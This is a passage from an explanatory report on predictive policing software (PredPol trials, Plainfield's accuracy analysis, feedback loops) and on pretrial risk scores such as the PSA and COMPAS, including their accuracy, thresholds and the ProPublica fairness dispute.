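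The trial randomized whether officers carried the software's map or the analysts', but not how long they spent in the boxes marked on it. Officers went when other calls left them free, so a quiet day would show more patrol time and less crime even if the patrols deterred nobody. Since this problem affects both software days and analyst days, the fair test is the difference between them, which is smaller than its standard error. The raw counts are also similar. The Foothill division had 346 target crimes on 62 software days and 347 on 62 analyst days, and North Hollywood's daily averages were 8.7 and 8.9. The software may still have helped, because the paper's estimated advantage, about 4 percent of crime, is too small for a trial of this length to detect reliably.

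The researchers also had a stake in the result. George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham co-founded PredPol, and three of their co-authors sat on its advisory board, as the paper discloses. The other two worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police. These ties don't make the accuracy figures wrong, but no independent team ran the trial that PredPol's product most depended on.

Shreveport's police built their own model to estimate the chance of at least one property crime in the next month in squares 400 feet wide. It used past crime, juvenile arrests and calls about disorder, and coloured a square orange at 40 percent and red at 60. Both groups of districts had overtime money for special operations. The three comparison districts sent officers to places where crimes had recently clustered, while the three test districts sent them to coloured squares. The trial was small, and RAND lists low statistical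 power first among the possible reasons for the null result. The police also never held the monthly meetings at which commanders were to agree on a common strategy, and the hours officers worked on the programme fell by more than 60 percent from start to finish.

Two of the three Shreveport districts recorded 35 percent less property crime than their comparison districts during the first four months, when effort was highest. Their commander had assigned two-officer cars, whose crews ignored routine calls, questioned people about recent break-ins and canvassed neighbours after each one. The third district, with a different commander and single officers who also answered calls, had no such drop. The drop looks more like an effect of policing methods than of maps, although four months of results from one command aren't enough to be sure. RAND doubted that departments needed a predictive map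 when they had an ordinary map of past crimes, and noted that the predicted hot spots hardly moved from month to month.

Philadelphia's experiment examined what officers should do once they have a map, a question Shreveport had left open. The police used HunchLab, a commercial system that combined crime history with data such as household income, rents, vacant homes and the distance to schools. In five districts, commanders told officers about the predicted squares at roll call. Five other districts also assigned a marked car to patrol almost only those squares, and another five did the same with an unmarked car. Each arrangement ran for eight hours a day in two three-month phases, the first targeting property crime and the second violence.

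Only the marked car made a visible difference, and only to property crime. The predicted squares also had 40 percent less property crime than expected in the eight hours after the car left, so offenders do not seem to have just waited for it to leave. But the squares were so small, and crimes in them so rare, that Ratcliffe and colleagues had trouble getting enough statistical power, and they doubted that the reductions were large enough to affect crime across a district. CrimeSolutions, a US Office of Justice Programs site that rates such projects, accepts the property crime result as statistically significant but rates the experiment "No Effects" overall, partly because violent crime rose in the roll-call districts. The comparison districts had neither the software nor the extra car, so the experiment cannot show whether the same car would have done as well on a route chosen by the local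 sergeant.

### Eighty boxes a day in Plainfield

Trials involve researchers, willing commanders and some effort to follow the map. Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000, bought PredPol outside a trial, and its police rarely used it. Patrols therefore could not have prevented many of the predicted crimes, which made the city a good place to check the forecasts. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 predictions from 25 February to 18 December 2018 with the city's crime reports. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate below half a percent.

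The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) used a fairly generous method. It counted a prediction as correct if a crime of the right type happened at any time in a shift of more than eleven hours, and it widened each prediction box from about 500 feet to 600 to allow for imprecise addresses. For robbery and aggravated assault, 32 of 5,722 predictions were correct (0.6 percent). For burglary the rate was 0.1 percent. Some predictions counted as wrong may have matched crimes that nobody reported, since fewer than half of victims of violence go to the police.

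The success rate of half a percent is low partly because the software marked so many boxes. It marked 80 a day, while the city had 336 crimes of the predicted types in the whole period, a little over one a day. Even perfect predictions, with one box for each crime, would have left about 79 of the 80 boxes empty and scored 1.4 percent. A better measure of the software's skill is the share of crimes it predicted, which was 34 of 336, or 10 percent. The Markup judged this slightly better than picking places at random, and pointed out that officers already know which blocks have the most crime.

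The success rate matters more to the officers who have to act on it. With about one crime for every 250 boxes, an officer who followed the map would spend many shifts watching blocks where nothing happened, and would probably stop people there. David Weisburd, a criminologist who had reviewed an early paper by PredPol's founders and approved of its ideas, told The Markup that sending police where no crime occurs is "a destructive issue", because "bad things could happen there."

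Plainfield's officials said they never used the software to direct patrols. Officers visited only 129 of the 23,760 predicted locations, and the department said those visits were coincidental. However, Geolitica's website carried praise from a former Plainfield sergeant who said he had trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes. The department paid $20,500 for the first year. In Elgin, Illinois, another former customer, the police chief wrote that officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience. Geolitica had warned her department that the software might not work well in places with little crime. Most block-wide squares have little crime on most days.

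### What came after PredPol

In 2023 WIRED reported that Geolitica would close at the end of the year. SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved its customers to a patrol-management product, but told The Markup that it had not bought any of the crime-prediction code. SoundThinking had owned HunchLab since 2018. Before Geolitica closed, it was already selling cheaper packages without forecasts. These mapped where officers had been and let a department choose its own places to patrol. The police in San Ramon, California, bought the cheapest one.

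Other researchers still map where crime is likely but question whether to respond with patrols. Newark, New Jersey, used risk terrain modelling, a method that looks for features of land and buildings associated with crime, and found that many aggravated assaults happened in vacant lots. A housing organisation used the results to decide which lots to build on first, and community groups turned others into lit green spaces. A wrong forecast does much less harm when it leads to a street light than when it leads to a patrol.

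Police interest in AI has since shifted towards searching evidence, as with the plate-reader tools that look for patterns of movement. *Камери, алгоритми й поліція*, from the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал, describes the change and gives the example of PoliceAI, a national centre that the British government launched in June 2026 with £75 million over three years. The government says AI cut the review of 800 hours of video in one kidnapping investigation to about three hours. *Police.AI*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, lists predictive analytics among the tools available to police but identifies facial-recognition vans as the first technology to get a centrally led expansion.

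Work on place forecasting continues. In February 2026 the University of South Florida and the Sarasota police began a pilot of a system meant to forecast crime patterns and help position patrols in real time. Britain's Home Office is spending £4 million on an interactive map of England and Wales to "detect, track and predict" theft, anti-social behaviour, knife crime and violence. Biometric Update's *UK Home Office explores policing with AI* reported in January 2026 that officials expected prototypes by April and a full rollout by 2030. Neither project's announcement included results, so the field evidence on whether forecasts reduce crime still comes from trials that began between 2011 and 2015. Newer software may rank squares better, but crime on a single block in a single shift remains rare.

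### When the patrol writes the next forecast

Forecasting software learns from police records, which depend partly on where police choose to go. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police have 60 records for district A and 40 for district B. The difference could be luck, since a split at least this uneven happens about 6 percent of the time when 100 crimes fall at random on two equal districts. Each day the department sends its one spare patrol to the district with more records, and the patrol finds and records one offence there.

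After 100 days, District A has 160 recorded offences and District B has 40. A's share of the records has grown from 60 to 80 percent, so it appears to have four times as much crime as B. The patrol would have found an offence a day in B as well, but it never went there, so the data contain nothing that could correct the error. If the patrol instead divided its time in proportion to the records, it would spend 60 days in A and 40 in B. The records would reach 120 and 80, and A's share would stay at 60 percent, so the false difference would persist but not grow.

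*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) shows, in a mathematical model, why police can keep returning to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate.

One reply is that most records come from victims and witnesses, who report crimes wherever the officers are, and that these reports should correct the data. They correct it only partly. Suppose victims in each district also report one crime a day. After 100 days A has 260 records and B has 140, so A's share is 65 percent instead of 80. However long the department continues, A gains two records a day and B gains one, so A's share rises towards two-thirds. Ensign and colleagues also find that, in their model, reported incidents weaken the loop but can't remove it by themselves.

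Police records are a better guide to where crime happens for some offences than for others. Burglary and car theft mostly reach the police because victims report them, and the Los Angeles trial was limited to forecasting crimes of this kind. Drug possession has no victim to report it, so the records largely show where officers searched. Victims' reports are also skewed. The Markup cites federal figures showing that Black, Latino and lower-income victims are more likely than others to report a crime, so a forecast based on reports alone could still send extra patrols to their neighbourhoods.

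Ensign and colleagues propose changing the data that go into the software, but not the software itself, so that it can learn the true crime rate. If the patrol visited district A 60 times and district B 40 times and found one offence on each visit, the totals would differ but the offences per visit would be equal, and a forecast using that rate would treat the districts alike. This correction requires a record of where officers went, which most of the departments that The Markup approached either did not have or would not release. It also requires some patrols in places that the map ranks low, because a department that always sends its patrol to the top-ranked district has no rate for the other one and cannot tell whether the map is right.

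Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated PredPol's model on police records from Oakland, California. According to *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019), the model marked predominantly Black neighbourhoods as hot spots, and arrests there would then become training data for the next round. The simulation shows what the software would have recommended, but not what officers would have done with the recommendation.

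The evidence from real departments is mixed on that point. In an earlier investigation of 38 jurisdictions, The Markup found that Geolitica's predictions fell disproportionately on low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods, which fits the Oakland result. But in the 11 departments that shared arrest data, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had forecast a crime there that day. A feedback loop can form only if officers follow the predictions, and Plainfield's officers did not.

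Where officers do follow the forecasts, the software can also underestimate risk. If patrols deter burglars, recorded burglaries on a dangerous block fall, and the software may send the patrols elsewhere even though they are working. The formula has no term for police presence, so it would treat the drop as unrelated to the patrols. Mohler and colleagues therefore suggest adding patrol times and locations to future models.

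## Scoring who will offend

Courts use forecasting software to rank defendants rather than squares on a map, and the judge sees the estimate for each named defendant. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is one of the best-documented risk scores in the United States. Its formula is public, so anyone who knows a defendant's record can calculate the result.

### The Public Safety Assessment, point by point

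The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, now Arnold Ventures, built the PSA. According to the foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), researchers gathered records of 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions and picked the nine factors that best predicted missed court dates, new arrests and new arrests for violence. *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's (2026) review of research on AI in the courts, reports that the points seem to come from logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of an outcome. The designers apparently rounded those multipliers to whole numbers.

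| Factor | Points: missed court | Points: new arrest | Points: new violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | – | 2 if 22 or younger | – |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2, plus 1 if aged 20 or younger |
| Another charge already pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Past misdemeanor conviction | 1 for a conviction of either kind | 1 | 1 for a conviction of either kind |
| Past felony conviction | (counted above) | 1 | (counted above) |
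| Past violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more | – |
| Missed court date longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Past jail or prison sentence of 14 days or more | – | 2 | – |
| Maximum | 7 | 13 | 7 |

The software converts the first two totals to scales from 1 to 6. For missed court, 0 points gives a score of 1, 1 point gives 2, 2 points give 3, 3–4 points give 4, 5–6 points give 5, and 7 points give 6. For a new arrest, 0 points gives a score of 1, 1–2 points give 2, 3–4 points give 3, 5–6 points give 4, 7–8 points give 5, and 9 or more give 6. The third total becomes a yes-or-no flag for violence, which appears at 4 or more points.

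Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the programme that now supports courts using the PSA, sets the rules. Its *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) requires assessors to use only official records and ignore anything the defendant tells them. Because no interview is needed, a jail can score everyone it books. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) also bans merging the three results into one, and bans adding up the points by hand because people make mistakes.

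The sums are still easy to follow. For example, a 22-year-old man arrested for stealing a car might have a pending drug charge, one misdemeanor conviction for shoplifting that brought a 20-day jail sentence, and one court date missed last year. On the scale for missing court, he gets 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed date, and the total of 4 points converts to a score of 4. On the scale for a new arrest, he gets 2 points for his age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction, 1 for the missed date and 2 for the sentence, and the total of 9 converts to a score of 6, the highest possible. He has only 2 points towards the violence flag, too few to receive it.

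Small differences in the facts can change his scores. If the police had arrested him after his 23rd birthday, or if the judge had given him 13 days for the shoplifting, he would have 7 points for a new arrest and a score of 5. The 20-day sentence counts even if he served only ten days of it. The missed court date counts even if he was in hospital, although staff can mention that to the judge. If he had two cases listed for the hearing he missed, it counts as two failures under the manual, and his missed-court score goes up to 5.

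The violence flag depends heavily on the new charge. If the police had arrested the same man for assault, the charge would add 2 points and he would be flagged, even though he has no violent conviction. Each jurisdiction also draws up its own list of violent offences. Multnomah County in Oregon, which includes Portland, counts first-degree burglary and abandoning a child as violent.

Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use the PSA statewide, and many counties in other states use it too. APPR estimates that the total is hundreds of thousands of assessments a year.

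### COMPAS and the rarity of machine learning

A defendant can't check a COMPAS score in this way. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial product that rates people from 1 to 10, and its owner, Equivant, formerly Northpointe, has published only part of how it works. The standard questionnaire has 137 items, some of them about the person's family and friends. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that researchers who tried to reconstruct the score found something close to a weighted sum, much like the PSA. One such attempt, Dressel and Farid's *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), matched the accuracy of COMPAS using only a person's age and number of past convictions.

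COMPAS isn't obviously worse than the PSA at predicting. According to the R Street Institute (2023), an American think tank, the original 2010 validation found COMPAS generally accurate on pretrial outcomes, with some inaccuracy on future violence, and a later study found good results. The well-known dispute over COMPAS concerns its error rates for Black and white defendants, which depend on where a court sets the cut-off. Secrecy is a separate problem. An outsider can spot a wrong conviction date in a PSA report and recalculate the score, but has to ask the company or the court about a COMPAS score.

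Neither tool uses much artificial intelligence in the current sense. In machine learning, a program tries many versions of a formula on past cases and keeps the one that predicts best. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one example in use in this field, at Pennsylvania's parole board. It uses a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions. Simulations give mixed evidence on whether such methods beat the older ones. According to the review, this is because learned models do best with rich data that contains complicated patterns, such as images, sound and text, whereas a court typically has a short list of facts such as age, past convictions and pending charges. Learned models are also harder to explain to a judge.

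### What an AUC of 0.7 means

The usual measure of accuracy for these tools is the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who missed court has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off, so it can be used to compare tools that different courts use in different ways.

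Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2021 review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, that found values from 0.64 to 0.73. A 2022 review of nine tools used in sentencing found 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. The scores are clearly better than guessing, but they put roughly a third of the pairs in the wrong order.

Evaluators describe an AUC between 0.64 and 0.70 differently. Sonoma County (2023), in California, calls it good. In *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, a validation of the PSA for the courts of New Mexico, Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) call it fair. In *Evidence to Move Forward*, a validation for Multnomah County, Lovins and Magnuson (2026) call it moderate and add that values above 0.70 are rare in criminal justice.

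In Multnomah County, the PSA had an AUC of 0.633 for missed court dates and 0.658 for new arrests. In two New Mexico court districts, the figures were 0.713 and 0.678. The AUC is less useful to a judge than the share of defendants at each score who went on to miss court or be arrested.

| Score | Missed court, Multnomah | Missed court, New Mexico | New arrest, Multnomah | New arrest, New Mexico |
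|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 10.0% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 25.5% | 16.8% | 15.7% | 12.2% |
| 3 | 27.8% | 27.2% | 19.1% | 20.3% |
| 4 | 35.3% | 36.7% | 25.9% | 28.1% |
| 5 | 43.6% | 50.0% | 30.1% | 34.0% |
| 6 | 43.2% | 51.5% | 32.4% | 40.4% |

The AUC does not measure the imaginary car thief's individual risk. He has a 6, the worst possible score for a new arrest. About 32 in 100 people with that score were arrested again in Multnomah County, and about 40 in 100 in New Mexico. So the best single guess is that he will not be arrested before his trial.

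The New Mexico figures also show that a score with a decent AUC can fail to flag most of the people it is meant to identify. A court that treated scores of 5 and 6 as high risk for missing court would have flagged 1,714 of the 10,871 defendants. About half of them missed court, but two-thirds of all the defendants who missed court had scored 4 or lower.

A tool can rank people well and still misstate their risk. If software doubled everybody's estimated risk, the order would stay the same and so would the AUC, but calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, would suffer. When a tool is well calibrated, about 30 percent of the people given a 30 percent chance have the outcome. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi complain that few validation studies report calibration. In New Mexico, the AUC for missed court was almost identical in the two districts, 0.704 and 0.700, yet 35 percent of defendants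 missed court in one and 21 percent in the other, so the same score may not mean the same risk in both.

Results vary more than the PSA's supporters tend to suggest. APPR's *PSA Research* says consistent findings across studies should give practitioners confidence. Yet Lovins and Magnuson found that the tool worked noticeably less well for felony cases, with an AUC of 0.59 for both outcomes, possibly because those cases last longer and give people more chances to fail. The tool worked better in New Mexico, where the sample consisted entirely of felonies. *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) advised the county to limit its use of the missed-court score in decisions about services.

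These studies have weaknesses. The New Mexico team could use only a fifth of the 53,268 cases it received, largely because jail records were missing or unreliable, and it had no race or ethnicity data for 65 percent of the people it kept. The team says it excluded defendants who stayed in custody, but its description of the sample lists only 83 percent as released. If the other 17 percent were in jail, they had no opportunity to miss court or be arrested on the street, so their clean records are not evidence of the score's accuracy. Courts also supervise people with high scores more closely, which may prevent some of them from missing court or being arrested and make the tool look less accurate than it is. Whether judges would predict better without a score is a separate and harder question.

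### An arrest is not an offence

The PSA's "new criminal arrest" outcome records what the police did, whether or not the person committed a crime. It counts a man who steals three cars without being caught as a success, and a man arrested by mistake as a failure, even if prosecutors drop the case the next day. The feedback problem that affects crime maps also affects personal scores, because the outcome and some of the inputs, such as past convictions and pending charges, depend on arrests.

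Studies differ in which arrests they count. APPR's *How the PSA Works* includes cases where an officer only issues a citation or summons. Lovins and Magnuson counted a new arrest only if it led to a jail booking, and the New Mexico team counted new arrests and new charges. These definitions may explain some of the difference between the two places in the table above. Sonoma County tested arrest, a filed charge and conviction as separate outcomes, which shows how much the choice matters. Conviction is a stricter test of guilt, but it misses more real offences and depends on prosecutors' decisions.

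"Failure to appear" is also broader than it sounds. It means that a defendant missed a hearing and the court responded, usually by issuing a warrant. It covers defendants who fled the state as well as those who got the date wrong.

### Rare crimes

The base-rate problem that undermines pattern searches of drivers is at its worst in predicting murder, even though murder seems the strongest case for prediction because preventing even one would justify a lot of effort. Suppose that 100 people in a population of one million will kill somebody. That is about a decade's worth of homicides in England and Wales, where there are roughly ten a year for every million people. Suppose also that a test catches 90 percent of future killers and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else.

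The test flags 90 of the 100 future killers. It also flags 1 percent of the other 999,900 people, which is 9,999. Of the 10,089 people flagged, 0.9 percent are future killers. A police force that acted on every flag would act against about 111 people who would not kill for each one who would, and it would still miss ten future killers.

The imaginary test is far better than any real one, with an AUC of about 0.95, compared with 0.73 at the top of the range for pretrial tools. But it flags one harmless person in 100. For half of its flags to be right, it would have to flag no more than one in 11,000, a reduction that no plausible improvement in software would achieve.

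Violence among defendants is much more common than murder in the general population, but the PSA's violence flag still predicts it poorly. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) found that 5.7 percent of 1,891 arrestees in Dane County, Wisconsin, were accused of a new violent crime within a year, while 27.7 percent were accused of a new crime of any kind.

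In New Mexico, 12.7 percent of flagged defendants had a new violent case, compared with 4.7 percent of the rest. The flagged group was riskier, but 87 percent of the people in it had no new violent case. The flag also missed most of the defendants who did. The published rates imply that it caught about 176 of roughly 620. In Multnomah County it caught roughly 49 of 431, and its AUC was 0.524, barely better than chance. The county had already suspected that the flag predicted poorly. Its judges have never seen the flag, and they use the other two scores only to decide how closely to monitor people they release. Lovins and Magnuson recommended that the county continue this practice.

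### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In 2013, Chicago police piloted the Strategic Subject List, which named 426 people whom a model rated most likely to be involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The first version linked people whom police had arrested together, on the theory that a person is in danger if his associates have been killed. Commanders received the names and were supposed to arrange a preventive contact, such as a visit from an officer.

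Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the pilot for RAND in *Predictions Put into Practice*. They compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it, and found no difference in the chance of being shot or killed. The list did not reduce homicide across the city either. Of the 405 people killed over the following year, three were on it, so preventing all three deaths would have lowered the total by less than 1%.

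People on the list were, however, more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The model may have found some real offenders. Another explanation, suggested by the evaluators, is that some officers used the list to find suspects when investigating shootings. If so, the list helped to produce the arrests that seemed to confirm it. The evaluators also found that it was unclear what officers in the field were supposed to do with the names, so the trial is a poor test of what a well-run programme of help might achieve.

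The police kept and expanded the list. Later versions dropped the network of associates and used facts such as age at latest arrest, past arrests for violence and past gunshot injuries. They gave nearly 400,000 people a score from 0 to 500. The department stopped using the scores in November 2019. Chicago's Office of Inspector General, in its *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), criticized the scores' reliability, the training of officers and the weak controls on who could see the scores. It also objected that they could penalize people for arrests that never led to a conviction.

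### Predicting who will be shot

In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (2022), Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues trained a model on Chicago police records for nearly 644,000 people to predict who would be shot in the next 18 months. Police hear about most people with gunshot wounds, regardless of who they are or where they live, so records of shooting victims depend much less on patrols than arrest records do.

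Of the 500 people the model ranked highest, 13 percent were shot within 18 months, 130 times the rate for the average Chicagoan. The other 87 percent, about 435 people, were not shot. The researchers also checked for racial skew and found that Black men who were shot were more likely than other victims to have had enough contact with the police for the model to score them, but that the model did not inflate their predicted risks on average.

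Whether 435 false positives are tolerable depends on what happens to the people flagged. If the city locked up all 500, it would needlessly imprison 435 people, along with the 65 shooting victims it meant to protect. If it offered all 500 a job and counselling, the 435 would get something they might well want, and the error would cost only money. Heller and colleagues calculate that a service that halved the risk of being shot would be worth up to $123,500 a person for this group. Halving the risk would prevent 6.5 shootings per 100 people, so the figure values each shooting avoided at about $1.9 million. They argue against using the predictions to direct the police.

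Offers of help can also do harm. Chicago's earlier list was meant partly to warn people in danger, but it seems to have become a list of suspects. Bristol's police used child-protection data in a similar way. Offering help to the wrong people does little harm only if they can refuse it and the police never see their names.

A risk model also can't show who will benefit from a programme to prevent violence. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2024) tested READI Chicago, which offered 18 months of paid work and cognitive behavioural therapy. The trial randomly assigned about 2,500 men to the programme or a control group. Some were chosen by an algorithm, and others were referred by outreach workers or as they left custody. An index of serious violence did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The clearest gains were among the men referred by outreach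 workers, who may have sensed who was ready to change, which arrest records don't show.

### Britain's homicide prediction project

The British project to profile possible murderers was originally called the Homicide Prediction Project. According to Statewatch's *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system*, the prime minister's office commissioned it, and the Ministry of Justice worked on it with the Home Office, Greater Manchester Police and London's Metropolitan Police. Statewatch learned of it through freedom-of-information requests and made it public in the spring of 2025. By then the ministry had renamed it "sharing data to improve risk assessment", according to a Guardian report reproduced in Statewatch's *Media coverage*.

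Statewatch and the government agree that the project exists but describe its purpose differently. Statewatch says the government aims to predict who will commit murder, and it regards the project as a step towards profiling people who have done nothing. According to released documents quoted in Artificial Lawyer's *‘Ministry of Justice Building Murder Prediction Tool’* (2025), the purpose is to "explore the power of MoJ datasets in relation to assessment of homicide risk". Officials say the work is for research and policy and that courts will not use it, according to Straight Arrow News' *UK developing ‘predictive tool’ to determine if someone will become a killer*. They say it is meant to find out whether data science can improve predictions of serious violence, how much local police data adds, and how such tools might help officials understand the risk an offender poses.

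They also disagree about whose records are involved. Straight Arrow News reports that a data-sharing agreement covers up to 500,000 people. The Guardian reported allegations that these include victims of crime. The ministry replied that it had used data only on people with at least one conviction, and that it wanted to understand which people on probation might go on to commit serious violence. It promised to publish a report later, but had released no test results when the project was first reported.

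The ministry's version, if accurate, improves the odds somewhat, because people with convictions kill more often than the general public. If future killers were ten times as common among them as in the earlier example, the same imaginary test would be right about one flagged person in twelve. That might justify an extra visit from the person's probation officer, but it would be a very weak reason to lock them up.

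## Choosing the score at which someone is stopped or detained

If a man on probation has a one-in-twelve chance of killing somebody, whether he should get an extra visit or be imprisoned depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. A score does not measure that, so whoever sets the threshold has to judge it. A short calculation shows what a given threshold commits a court to.

### A threshold from two costs

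Suppose a judge can detain a defendant or release him, and that detention always prevents the offence he would otherwise have committed. The judge can go wrong by detaining someone who would have stayed out of trouble, at a cost of C_FP (for false positive), or by releasing someone who offends, at a cost of C_FN (for false negative). Let r be the defendant's risk. Detention carries an expected cost of (1 − r) × C_FP and release carries an expected cost of r × C_FN. Detention is the cheaper choice when

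r > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold for detention depends only on how bad a missed offence is relative to a needless detention. If a missed offence is four times as bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20 percent. If the two are equally bad, it is 50 percent.

People disagree widely about the ratio. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites estimates that put the cost of a missed offence at anywhere from 2.6 to more than 15 times that of a false alarm. A ratio of 2.6 gives a threshold of 28 percent, and a ratio of 15 gives about 6 percent. In Multnomah County, a court using 28 percent would detain only defendants with a 5 or a 6 on the PSA's scale for a new arrest. A court using 6 percent would detain everyone, because even defendants with the lowest score had a 7.5 percent rate of new arrests. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century jurist, thought it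 better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Read as a ratio, his maxim gives a threshold of 91 percent, and no PSA score comes close to that. (He was writing about convictions, and a bail decision is not supposed to be a punishment.)

The formula can also be used in reverse. Any threshold officials pick implies a ratio between the harms of the two kinds of error, even if they never discuss those harms. If they visit every man with a one-in-twelve chance of killing, they act as if a murder were at least eleven times as bad as a needless visit, which hardly anyone would dispute. If they imprison all of these men, they act as if a murder were at least eleven times as bad as a needless imprisonment, which many people would dispute.

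The formula puts no cost on jailing a defendant who would have offended, although he also loses his liberty and the county still pays for the cell. If detention costs the same whether or not the defendant would have offended, the four-to-one ratio gives a threshold of 25 percent instead of 20. A single ratio also can't cover every outcome, because a missed hearing is less serious than a stabbing and a night in jail is less serious than three months.

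### Who draws the line

The PSA's points are the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction adopts its own Decision Making Framework, a table that converts the scores into a recommendation on release, bail and monitoring. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework as the part that reflects local circumstances and values. Two counties can therefore give the same defendant identical scores and recommend different things.

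*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) describes the framework that Dane County, Wisconsin, used during its trial of the PSA. If the scores for missing court and for a new arrest were both below 5, the recommendation was a signature bond, which lets the defendant go home on a written promise. Otherwise it was cash bail. The framework also automatically recommended cash bail for several serious violent charges, for extradited defendants and for anyone with the violence flag. The county has since changed the framework.

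Under those rules, the imaginary car thief, who scores 4 for missing court and 6 for a new arrest, gets a recommendation of cash bail. That would not change if he had either turned 23 before the arrest or received a shorter sentence for the shoplifting. If both were true, his new-arrest score would fall to 4 and the recommendation would become a signature bond.

If Dane County's defendants behaved like New Mexico's, the line between 4 and 5 corresponded to a 28 to 34 percent chance of a new arrest and a 37 to 50 percent chance of a missed court date. Applying the formula in reverse implies that the county treated a new arrest as about two to two and a half times as bad as a needless bail order, and a missed court date as at most 1.7 times as bad. Officials may never have thought about it in these terms. Cash bail is also milder than detention for a defendant who can pay it, so the figures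 are only a rough guide.

Whether a cutoff is in the right place is hard to test, because a fixed rule gives everyone with the same scores the same recommendation, which leaves no similar defendants with a different recommendation to compare. Ben-Michael and colleagues dealt with this by accepting a new rule only if it would do no worse than the old one under the least favourable assumptions that fitted the data. For the violence flag, the result depended on how much weight they gave to a new violent offence. With a low enough weight they could safely flag fewer people, and with a high weight they kept the existing rule. For the choice between a signature bond and cash bail, the data were too noisy to justify any change, but this does not show that the county's existing cutoff was right.

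Judges can disregard the cutoff score. According to RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?*, most jurisdictions offer the recommendations only as advice, and judges frequently ignore them.

### ProPublica and the developer of COMPAS

The best-known argument about a threshold began in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS in Broward County, Florida. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, its reporters used names and birth dates to match the scores of people the county had assessed before trial in 2013 and 2014 to later criminal records. A check of 400 cases found errors in about 4 percent. The reporters counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. ProPublica treated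 both medium and high scores as a flag because, according to the developer's guide, they "garner more interest from supervision agencies than low scores".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged | 59% | 35% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those who reoffended (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
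| Reoffended, among those flagged (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its conclusion on the two error rates in the table. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants not to have been flagged. ProPublica also estimated that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants with the same age, sex, criminal history and later record.

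Northpointe, the developer, replied that a flag meant about the same thing for both groups, since roughly six in ten flagged defendants reoffended whatever their race (the last row of the table). This property is called predictive parity. Other critics of ProPublica showed that COMPAS was also calibrated by race, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. ProPublica answered that this was how the company's customers, mainly judges, saw the matter, and that it looked very different to defendants wrongly classed as future criminals.

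*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had mishandled the two-year cut-off, which left too many reoffenders in the data set. Neither side noticed the error at the time. Correcting it lowers the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. The false positive and false negative rates barely change, so ProPublica's main finding stands, but the predictive values fall. If the error rates are held constant, the share of all flagged defendants who reoffended drops from 61 to about 52 percent.

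### Why the two measures conflict

Each side had described the same table correctly. Chouldechova showed that the two kinds of fairness cannot both hold when the groups reoffend at different rates, and that no redesign of the software could have avoided this. Her proof is one line:

FPR = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × (1 − FNR)

- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who would not reoffend whom the software flags.
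- p is the group's base rate, the share who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the software fails to flag.

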